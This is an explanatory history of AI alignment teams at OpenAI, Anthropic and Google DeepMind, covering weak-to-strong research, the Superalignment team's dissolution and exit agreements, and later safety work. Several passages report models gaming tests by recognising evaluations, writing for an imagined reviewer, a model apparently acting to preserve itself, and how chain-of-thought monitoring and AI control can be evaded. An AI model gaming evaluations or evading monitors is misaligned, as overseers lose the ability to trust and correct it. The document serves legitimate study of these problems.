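Here *s* is the student's probability of "yes", *w* is the teacher's, and *ŝ* is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for a mismatch between a prediction and its target. Training minimizes the total loss. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The researchers set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch became "yes", because the datasets had roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

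Suppose the teacher assigns "yes" a probability of 0.4 and a large student assigns it 0.9, which rounds up to 1. With α at 0.75, the student's effective target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, whereas under ordinary fine-tuning it would be 0.4.

The method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest teacher trained the largest student. It helped less, or slightly hurt performance, when the two models were close in size. The balancing step requires questions with only a few possible answers, so the method would need changes to train a model that writes code or essays.

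In chess, the researchers tried bootstrapping, the idea at the centre of the Superalignment plan. A small model taught a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for a still larger one, with two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest. Several small steps worked better than one big one, especially for the largest students. But early tests found only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. Bootstrapping may help where the main difficulty is a large gap between teacher and student, but these results do not show that it works in general.

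For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without using data on which answers people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. They raised it to between 30% and 40% by also stopping training at the best moment, but to find that moment they had to look at the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have.

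Students first improve and then start to pick up the teacher's mistakes, so it matters when training stops. When the gap in size was large, this decline could begin before the student had seen all the training examples once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later analyzed the problem mathematically for classification tasks, deriving upper and lower bounds on the student's error. It finds that the weak teacher must itself be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. It also concludes that developers should avoid training the student too long on weak labels.

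### Are weak models good stand-ins for people?

Burns and colleagues raised the obvious objection to their experiment, that a small language model and a human supervisor make different kinds of mistakes. They also tested how much this difference matters.

The researchers made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error, and the students' results varied widely. Students could not predict random errors, so they learned the underlying task and did much better than their labels. They hardly improved on the teacher when its errors were easy to reproduce, because they learned those errors too.

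In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question that stated the teacher's answer, so the student could imitate the teacher perfectly by reading that sentence. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

This is probably the most worrying result for the Superalignment plan. In the main experiment, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but nobody had trained them to predict what small models get wrong. Frontier models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a superhuman one would probably be very good at predicting which answers a human supervisor will approve. It could learn to give those answers even when it has better ones. The main results may therefore be too optimistic.

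Burns and colleagues also acknowledged that GPT-4's pretraining data came largely from people and probably contained questions much like the ones in the experiment. A superhuman model might have abilities that no human text demonstrates, and these could be harder to draw out. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach newer vision models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. The newer models still recovered about half of the gap, so the effect does not depend entirely on having seen human answers.

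The team replied that its setup was a starting point that researchers could make more realistic. It proposed checking the results with human teachers, for example by having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest models. The team had also left out the reinforcement learning that normally follows reward modelling. A reward model can score well on a fixed test and still have flaws that another model learns to exploit, so high accuracy alone would not have shown that developers could safely use the reward model for training.

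Despite these limits, the experiment gave researchers a number they could try to improve. It also needed no human raters and worked with any pair of models, including small ones that academics could afford. OpenAI published the code.

### Grants for outside researchers

In the same month, OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme for research on aligning superhuman AI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for compute and other research costs.

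Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, announced the programme on his site For Our Posterity and gave applicants until 18 February 2024. It covered weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability, scalable oversight, and other topics such as honesty and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised to respond within four weeks of the closing date.

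The grants could increase the number of alignment researchers outside the frontier developers, and a student could begin with the published code and two small models. The grants did less for external oversight, because recipients could buy compute but OpenAI still decided who could study its strongest models and their training data. Researchers who hope for another grant may also hesitate to criticise OpenAI, though a university post gives them more independence than a job at the company would.

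### Who aligns the automated researcher?

Many critics thought the plan assumed what it was supposed to achieve. As Filan put it to Leike, an AI system that can solve alignment has to be creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about how AI systems go wrong. Such a system already sounds dangerous, and if people can make it safe, it is unclear what they still need it to solve.

Leike replied that the first system would not have to pursue long-term goals. Researchers could give it small, separate tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, and combine the results themselves. Dividing the work this way might make the system less capable, but OpenAI could accept that because the system would not have to compete with commercial products. The team could also test whether a model was good at dangerous things, such as copying its own weights out of the company, before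 it became good enough to help with alignment.

Filan doubted that the tasks would stay small, because a system needs some idea of the larger goal to choose a useful next experiment. Leike agreed, but thought that researchers could put the goal in the prompt and reward each suggestion according to whether it looked promising. They would not have to train the system on the outcome of a four-year project. Avoiding such training makes long-term scheming less likely, but the approach again depends on people recognising good research.

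Leike relied on the 2022 plan's claim that research is easier to evaluate than to produce. People can choose a good phone without being able to build one, and a manager can often tell that an employee is doing well without being able to do the job. He admitted that science is a difficult case, since fraudulent research has sometimes gone undetected for decades. AI assistants could help check research, but they might learn to write criticisms that merely sound convincing. Leike considered this one of the main problems the team had to solve, and he proposed testing it with deliberately deceptive models.

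So the reply turns a circular plan into a gradual one, provided that people can check each step. Leike was more worried about measuring how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned. Burns and colleagues wrote that the plan also requires that pretrained models are not already deceptive, and that AI progress is gradual enough for moderately superhuman systems to finish the alignment work before much stronger ones appear. They did not claim these assumptions were true.

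There was also the old worry that an automated alignment researcher could speed up AI development in general. Leike now argued that alignment would gain more from automation because so few people worked on it. This is right if both fields receive a similar number of AI researchers. If automation instead makes each field ten times as productive, alignment stays just as far behind. The number of AI researchers in each field depends largely on how much compute a developer gives it, so whether Leike's argument held depended partly on how the 20% pledge was interpreted.

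### Should OpenAI have paused instead?

Some critics wanted OpenAI to stop building stronger models until it knew how to control them. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira made the case in The Information that July, under the headline "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead".

Leike shared the company's earlier view that stopping alone would achieve little. Even if all five leading developers agreed to stop, new companies could replace them, and cheaper chips would keep lowering the cost of training a powerful model. He welcomed any extra time that governments or companies could arrange, but wanted alignment research to be ready even if they arranged none.

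Leike said that if capabilities advanced quickly and the team had not succeeded after four years, the team would have to publish its evidence and make the case for slowing down. The leading developers would then need to work out a response together. He also wanted governments involved, possibly through an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. His argument gives good reasons to prepare for a world without a pause, but it is a weaker justification for OpenAI to keep training more capable models in the meantime, since each new model also puts pressure on its rivals.

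Leike recognised that working at an AI company could create competing incentives. He still thought such companies were among the best places for alignment research because, as OpenAI often argued, safety researchers need the best models. OpenAI had GPT-4 for eight months before its public release, which gave his colleagues time to study and improve it while almost no one outside the company had access. But Leike would not decide whether to release a dangerous system. OpenAI carried out internal safety reviews, and its nonprofit board could block a release even if there was a commercial reason for it.

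## The end of Superalignment and the departures from OpenAI, 2023 to 2024

On 17 November 2023, four months after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, its nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. One of those directors was Sutskever, who led the team with Leike and was its most senior member. He voted for the dismissal and told Altman himself. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

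### The board crisis and the safety staff

When OpenAI put Sutskever in charge of its most prominent safety programme, he was apparently already building a case against Altman, its chief executive. Sutskever testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an early backer, over OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying".

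It is less clear how much safety concerns influenced the directors. OpenAI commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale and published a summary, which attributes the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. Outsiders cannot check the summary against the full findings because, as Tech Brew noted, the investigation never produced a written report.

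But trust and safety are hard to separate here. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Mira Murati's testimony that, when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. A board of directors that relies on executives for information cannot supervise safety if it doubts what they say. Murati testified under oath in Elon Musk's case against Altman, and the jury sided with Altman (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). The jury was deciding Musk's claims, so its verdict does not settle whether Altman misled Murati or the board.

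Safety staff did not all support the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, was among the first to sign. Sutskever soon said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's action. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman lost their seats, as the Democratic lawmakers Warren and Trahan pointed out in a letter to him.

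For the people working on long-term safety, this removed a possible check on management. The nonprofit board could still overrule Altman in principle, but it no longer included most of the people who had tried. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, had begun to think about leaving before the crisis. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the loss of three directors focused on AGI safety "sealed the deal".

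Sutskever also came to lead Superalignment in name only. Some reports said he was leading the team remotely, but *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team's work who said he had no access to that work after November 2023 and played no part in directing it. They also thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about compute.

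### How the team ended

William Saunders, a Superalignment researcher, resigned in February 2024. On 11 April, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, accusing them of leaking confidential information. Izmailov was a lead author of the weak-to-strong experiment, and Aschenbrenner had announced the team's grants programme. In *OpenAI: Exodus*, Zvi judges from public information that the breach was technical and harmless, but allows that OpenAI may have had no choice. He also mentions that people described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. That gives OpenAI a possible motive for treating him harshly, but it isn't evidence that the accusation was false.

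Kokotajlo left the same month, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

In mid-May, a day after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He praised his colleagues and said he was confident that they would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned," then explained his decision in a series of posts on 17 May. OpenAI then told the rest of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs at the company.

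Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and had finally reached a breaking point. He thought the company should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and effects on society as well as alignment. Safety culture, he wrote, had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was criticizing the whole company, so more money for Superalignment alone would not have addressed his concerns.

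Altman and Brockman replied jointly, pointing to OpenAI's early calls for international governance of AGI, its work to make GPT-4 safe to release, and its Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing severe risks from new models. They promised rigorous testing and said they would accept delays if a model did not meet their safety standards. They called scalable oversight, one of the team's main subjects, a hard problem that still needed solving. They did not mention the compute pledge or say who would now lead the work.

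Kahn took the reply to mean that OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was building and less on working out how to make future ones safe. If so, OpenAI changed its research programme as well as its team structure. Superalignment's founders had created the team because they expected ordinary testing to fail once people could no longer judge a model's output.

OpenAI told Axios that it was redistributing the team's work across the company (*OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Less than two weeks after the dissolution, it announced a Safety and Security Committee, with 90 days to review its safeguards and make recommendations to the board. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had begun training its next frontier model (Fortune, 2024). It had therefore lost both leaders of its alignment programme at about the point when, according to the timing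 argument, a developer most needs such leaders. The new committee consisted of Altman and three other directors, half of the board at the time, so Altman helped to review the priorities that Leike had criticised him for.

### The evidence on compute

Leike's posts are the strongest evidence that the team was short of compute. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months, had sometimes struggled for compute, and was finding it harder to do its research. He gave no figures and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its pledge.

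The details come mostly from half a dozen people who spoke to Kahn anonymously. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. According to these sources, Superalignment's regular budget was always far below 20%, and senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually delivered the refusals, and Murati and others helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Someone from the team also told TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, but that person may have been one of Kahn's sources.

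Five of Kahn's six sources said the team's problems got worse after the board crisis, which suggests that Sutskever's defeat left the team without protection. The sixth said the problems had been there from the start. If that is right, OpenAI was holding back compute even while Sutskever, the team's leader, sat on the board, and his falling-out with Altman cannot fully explain the problems.

Two years later, a New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. A first-year share that small clearly broke the pledge if OpenAI had meant to reserve a fifth of its July 2023 capacity every year. If it had meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it could have given the team that little and still not have broken the pledge when it closed the team after ten months. OpenAI does seem to have given Superalignment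 much less than most outsiders expected, but the pledge's wording is too vague for anyone to prove more than that.

The reports also don't compare Superalignment with other teams. Every AI company was short of chips in 2024, and OpenAI presumably refused requests from its product and research groups too. But it had not publicly promised those groups compute, as it had Superalignment.

On 22 July 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and how it was doing so. Their footnotes cite the Fortune report, which had drawn on anonymous insiders and appeared two months earlier. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). He added that OpenAI had always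 meant the commitment for the whole company, not for a single team. Altman said the same in a post that NDTV reproduced.

OpenAI had some basis for this answer, since Leike himself had said in 2023 that the compute was not necessarily for his own team. But the original pledge was for aligning superintelligence, while the 2024 version was for "safety", which can also cover abuse monitoring, content filters and tests of current products. A company needs these anyway to sell its models. OpenAI did not tell the senators how much compute it had used so far, so they could not check the claim any better than anyone else could.

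### The exit agreements

Many of Kahn's sources had a personal reason to stay anonymous. They feared for their jobs, their equity in OpenAI, or both. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, explained the second fear on 17 May, the same day that Leike posted his criticisms. Zvi reproduces the main clauses and Piper's account of how they worked:

1. Many employees received more of their pay in profit participation units, a form of equity, than in salary. They could sell these units only at events that OpenAI organised.
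2. The papers they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If they did not, they would lose their vested units, which they had already earned.
3. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past matters. OpenAI's version also banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the ban existed.
4. OpenAI could still keep people who had signed out of the sales events, so they had reason to stay on good terms with it.

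The ban covered opinions based on public information. By Piper's reading, a former researcher might break it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest paper was weak. She also reported that the other leading AI companies had no similar policy.

Piper's second report, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, described two people whom OpenAI had given only seven days to sign. One former employee refused and hired a lawyer. The company then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that it could prevent him from selling it. Kokotajlo also refused, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, though not to reveal its confidential information, and helped make the terms public.

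Altman apologised the day after Piper's first report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published April 2023 incorporation papers, signed by Altman, for the company that holds OpenAI's equity. They included the sort of language he said he had not known about, and Business Insider contrasted them with his denial. Other senior executives had signed similar terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. The papers make Altman's account harder to accept, although executives sign many documents they have not read closely.

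OpenAI told former employees in May and again in July that it would not cancel their vested equity, whatever they had signed. It rewrote its exit papers and, in its reply to the senators, promised not to enforce non-disparagement terms except where both sides had agreed to them. The senators had also asked OpenAI to give up any power to keep critics out of equity sales. OpenAI responded only by repeating that it had never cancelled anyone's equity, which left open whether it could still exclude critics from sales.

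Before May 2024, the terms meant that criticism could cost a departing safety researcher a fortune, so silence or a friendly farewell was very weak evidence that all was well. Sutskever may have been sincere when he expressed confidence in OpenAI, but readers had no way to tell. The ban on criticism would also have applied to anyone who moved from OpenAI to an independent evaluator or a government institute, where they would have been unusually well placed to assess the company's models but forbidden to criticise them in public.

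### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and most of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

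- not to ban criticism of the company over AI risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay
- to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let current and former staff discuss these concerns openly, including in public, if they protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed

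The first commitment would have stopped OpenAI from using its exit terms against anyone with a safety concern. The fourth would have required far more of companies, because it let employees judge when the official channels had failed and how much to reveal. A company with valuable secrets would understandably refuse that. The second was something of a compromise, since it would have given outsiders the information without making it public.

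Some readers thought the signatories had produced little evidence. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in Kokotajlo's accompanying press interview. He said that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The article suggested that the signatories' agreements with OpenAI probably kept them from saying more. The case for the four commitments does not depend on any particular scandal, but without examples, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's staff were worried about something they had seen or about where the company was heading.

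That August, Kokotajlo and Saunders used their freedom to speak by writing to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. They argued that OpenAI's objections to the bill "do not seem in good faith". Lawmakers rarely hear such criticism from a company's recent employees.

### Later departures in 2024

In July, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from leading its Preparedness team to working on AI reasoning. He had set up the team the previous year to test models for catastrophic risks before release. The Information reported that OpenAI had described his new job as a "bigger role" in research. A person who had seen the announcement thought it looked less prominent than his old one.

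John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, left in August. OpenAI had put him in charge of its alignment research only in May, after Leike resigned. Schulman said he was leaving to concentrate on alignment and return to technical work, not because of any lack of support from OpenAI. Jeffrey Wu had left in July. Leike, Schulman and Wu had written the company's 2022 alignment plan, and all three left within two years of its publication.

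Brundage resigned in October as senior adviser for AGI Readiness, and OpenAI closed the team of that name. The team had examined whether the company and the wider world were prepared for more capable AI. Its economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and OpenAI divided the rest of the staff among other groups. Some projects went to a new Mission Alignment team.

Brundage's farewell was much friendlier than Leike's. He still thought people could do a great deal of good by working at OpenAI, and the company had offered to support his independent work. But he wrote that its limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. Kokotajlo had separately described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risk and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was published. This complaint is particularly important to outside overseers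 because published research is one of the few ways they can learn what a company's safety staff have found. Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. He later founded an institute for AI auditing.

Lilian Weng, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, left in November.

By then, about half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to a widely repeated estimate from Kokotajlo. He told Goldman in August that about 16 of roughly 30 remained. He knew the group well and named people who had left, but he had been gone for four months himself. There is no official list of AGI safety staff, and the total depends on how the group is defined. Kokotajlo also could not say why each person had left. OpenAI gave no figure of its own and told Goldman only that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate about the risks.

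The author list of the weak-to-strong paper is easier to check than Kokotajlo's estimate. Seven of the twelve people on it had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024, less than nine months after publication: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Wu. The sample is small and doesn't cover the whole team, but the count is close to his estimate and doesn't depend on his memory.

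The table shows where some of the best-known people went, including several who worked on safety or governance outside Superalignment.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-leader of Superalignment | Founded Safe Superintelligence, a new AI company |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment | Anthropic, leading alignment research |
| John Schulman | Head of alignment research after Leike | Anthropic |
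| Cullen O'Keefe | Policy and law | Institute for Law & AI, a nonprofit |
| Miles Brundage | AGI Readiness | Independent policy research |
| Aleksander Mądry | Head of Preparedness | Reasoning research at OpenAI |

Both of Superalignment's leaders left OpenAI for other companies that build advanced AI. The two departing employees who took up independent work had worked on policy and governance, so the departures did little to ease outside overseers' shortage of technical experts.

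### A lost contest or a sensible merger?

Many observers concluded that OpenAI had stopped caring about the danger of AI. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, makes the most careful argument for this view. Salib, a law professor, thinks it unlikely that the team had simply become unnecessary and its leaders resentful, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have found equally prestigious work making models more capable. He also argues that OpenAI was the best place in the world for people worried about AI to work, so they would leave only if they believed the company had abandoned safety research.

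The last step of Salib's argument is too strong. OpenAI was not the only company with frontier models in 2024, and Leike was working at Anthropic within weeks. His move shows that he expected to do better alignment research elsewhere. That is a serious criticism of OpenAI, but it does not mean that all alignment research there had ended. Salib also says little about the possibility that OpenAI had closed the team but continued the research.

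OpenAI said it had folded the team into its wider research organisation. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating Superalignment from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people training a model can notice problems sooner and may find it easier to get their methods adopted. Kokotajlo, who had no wish to flatter the company, confirmed that some of his friends had moved to other teams and continued similar projects. Schulman's praise for the leadership's commitment also counts in OpenAI's favour, though he was a founder of the company and had good reason to leave on good terms.

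Researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought that fears of human extinction were exaggerated. On their view, a shift towards the safety of current models would be an improvement, contrary to what the critics argued. OpenAI could hardly use this defence, because it had itself warned of extinction when it launched the team.

On balance, the evidence suggests that Superalignment lost a contest for resources. Leike described the shortage publicly, several colleagues supported him, and neither Altman and Brockman's reply nor the later letter to the senators denied that managers had refused the team's requests. The refusals came before the May 2024 merger, so the merger cannot explain them. The merger may still have been good for some of the research that survived, but it clearly took away a team with its own leader and a public promise of compute, which had at least given outsiders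 something specific to ask about.

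## Alignment teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers, 2024 to 2026

Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic before the end of the month. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reported that he planned to work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automating alignment research. The Superalignment team he had co-led at OpenAI had worked on all three, so much of its research agenda moved with him to a competitor.

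### Anthropic's safety groups

Anthropic splits its safety work among several groups. Leike's alignment team helps train Claude, the company's family of models, and tests how it behaves. The team is also responsible for Claude's persona, the character the model adopts as an assistant. An interpretability team studies what happens inside the models, and a Frontier Red Team looks for the limits of what they can do. Safeguards work covers defences against misuse.

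The alignment team's work now extends well beyond the supervision of superhuman AI. The Verge reported that Andrea Vallone, who joined the team to work under Leike, had spent three years at OpenAI and built a research team there on "model policy". She had worked on questions such as how a model should respond when a user shows early signs of mental distress, which is already a problem with today's chatbots.

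Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's protections. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that would match or beat the combined work of the hundreds of people in this programme, at least against its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached the goal in October, almost three months early. The company had compared an automated system with the results of bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic designed and scored this comparison itself. If the result holds up, the company can fix such flaws faster, but it also has less need for outsiders who might tell the public about them.

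Outsiders can also join Anthropic's research temporarily through its Fellows Program. In one project, Kola Ayonrinde improved the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. The original version averaged information from many positions in a text, including some that added mostly noise. The new version sorts the positions into clusters and learns to ignore the unhelpful ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released the code in *Circuits Updates*, so researchers elsewhere can use the tool on any model whose weights they have.

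Anthropic has lost safety researchers too. Schulman left in February 2025, about six months after joining from OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, another former safety researcher there, has warned that AI is developing faster than people can control it, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* noted.

### How inside findings changed a training run and a test

In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing for an imaginary reviewer, and Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training environments. This is a clear case of an alignment problem leading a developer to change a model before release. An outsider testing the finished model might well have noticed the same habit, but could not have restarted training from a point before it formed.

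Someone at Anthropic clearly had the authority to interrupt that run, but it is not clear that the alignment team could do so against executives' wishes.

Inside access also helped Anthropic discover that one of its own tests had stopped working. When the company audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

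Anthropic's interpretability researchers corrected for this by changing the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A steering vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to some idea or tendency. The researchers subtracted the vector for the idea "this is a test" and repeated the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

This figure is only a rough correction, because the subtraction removed just part of the model's awareness and interfering with activations can disturb behaviour in other ways. But an evaluator who could only send the model prompts would have seen a perfect score. Anthropic had to correct its test before anyone could know whether the model needed changes.

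Google DeepMind found that its Gemini models sometimes behaved worse when they recognized a test, because they interpreted it as a test of strategic ability. Evaluators therefore can't assume that recognizing a test always makes a model behave better.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a tool that put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model they wanted to study:

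1. The first copy receives a set of activations and writes a description of them.
2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activations.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry useful information.

This procedure does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods. In the audit before release, the tool revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. It also helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, sometimes without access to that model's training data.

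### Google DeepMind's alignment team

Google DeepMind's main group working on extreme risks is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), led by Rohin Shah. According to a 2025 Google DeepMind hiring notice, the team grew out of two earlier teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the team's work under seven headings in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*.

| Area | Main work |
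|---|---|
| Agent control and monitorability | Reading models' written reasoning and monitoring AI agents inside Google |
| Deep alignment | Improving the way Google trains Gemini |
| Interpretability | Using models' internals to solve safety problems |
| Amplified oversight | Helping weak overseers to train stronger AI systems, mostly through debate |
| Alignment evaluations | Testing whether models try to sabotage their work |
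| Frontier safety | Assessing severe risks with many other Google teams |
| Causal alignment | Developing a theory of agents' beliefs and goals |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) sets out the DeepMind team's overall plan, which has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, with the help of amplified oversight, DeepMind's name for scalable oversight. The second, which researchers call AI control, uses monitoring and restricted access to stop a misaligned model from doing much harm if that training fails.

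The team's plan is much the same in outline, but its daily work has changed a lot. The team used to avoid working on Gemini's current problems because doing so took a great deal of effort and seemed to reveal little about future dangers. Shah and Farquhar now think that today's models are probably similar to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research, so progress on aligning them has a good chance of carrying over to those later models. Some early training choices may also be hard to reverse, and if AI advances quickly, a near-future Gemini model could help build its successors.

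This is close to the timing argument, since a team that cannot tell which model will matter most has good reason to work on the next one. Shah and Farquhar call the present stage the "midgame". In another post, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) admit that their focus on future systems probably made them late to some useful work on present ones.

DeepMind's team still works on how to supervise much stronger AI, including through debate. One problem is that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones and hide a false step among them. Its opponent may know that something is wrong but be unable to find the step. In DeepMind's version, called prover-estimator debate, the opponent instead assigns each claim a probability, and the dishonest debater must point out which probability is unreasonable. It can't do this because it can't sort through its own claims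 any better than anyone else can. This progress is theoretical, and the team had not yet published its more recent experiments on debate.

Another method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes what a model is rewarded for. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward a series of actions for its final result, so the model may learn a trick that takes several steps to work. With MONA, an overseer rewards each step according to whether it looks like a good idea, given its likely future benefits. The model then has no reason to set up a trick that the overseer would not approve of at the start, but it may also miss good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. Leike had suggested something similar for OpenAI's automated researcher.

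DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework turns some of this research into company policy. It describes dangerous capabilities and the precautions Google expects to take when a model reaches them. Shah and Farquhar say Google was the first company to add a section on misalignment to such a framework. Later versions added harmful manipulation and lower thresholds for less severe risks. Shah and Farquhar think the framework led Google to start work on some defences well before it needed them. They claim real influence over Google's internal decisions, but they do not claim that their team can stop a training run or a release.

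### Interpretability research turns to present-day problems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. DeepMind's interpretability researchers, led by Neel Nanda, concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They hoped each component would correspond to something a person could recognise, but when they tried to use the components for practical tasks, the results were mostly negative.

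In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that they had turned from this ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could solve directly. One result was the use of probes, small classifiers that detect signs of trouble in a model's activations. Nanda's team helped add them to Gemini's defences against misuse. The team also investigates suspicious behaviour. In one case a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but the researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions. Researchers with inside access can therefore identify false alarms as well as false reassurances.

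Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult, while translating its activations into text was going well. The team still does some basic research on how models think and how they apply what they learn in training to new situations.

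This is partly because reading what models write may soon reveal less. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. DeepMind's researchers had argued that this text is a valuable safety tool even though it often misrepresents how a model reached its answer. A model can solve an easy problem without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may play no part in the answer, but on a hard enough problem it needs to write down intermediate steps, which a monitor can read. DeepMind's experiments supported this argument, and its researchers devised a measure of how much reasoning a given type of model can do without writing.

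Models may soon solve problems without the written steps they once needed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both trends make it more urgent to find ways to monitor what happens inside the model. DeepMind is also preparing for models whose written reasoning no longer helps with monitoring.

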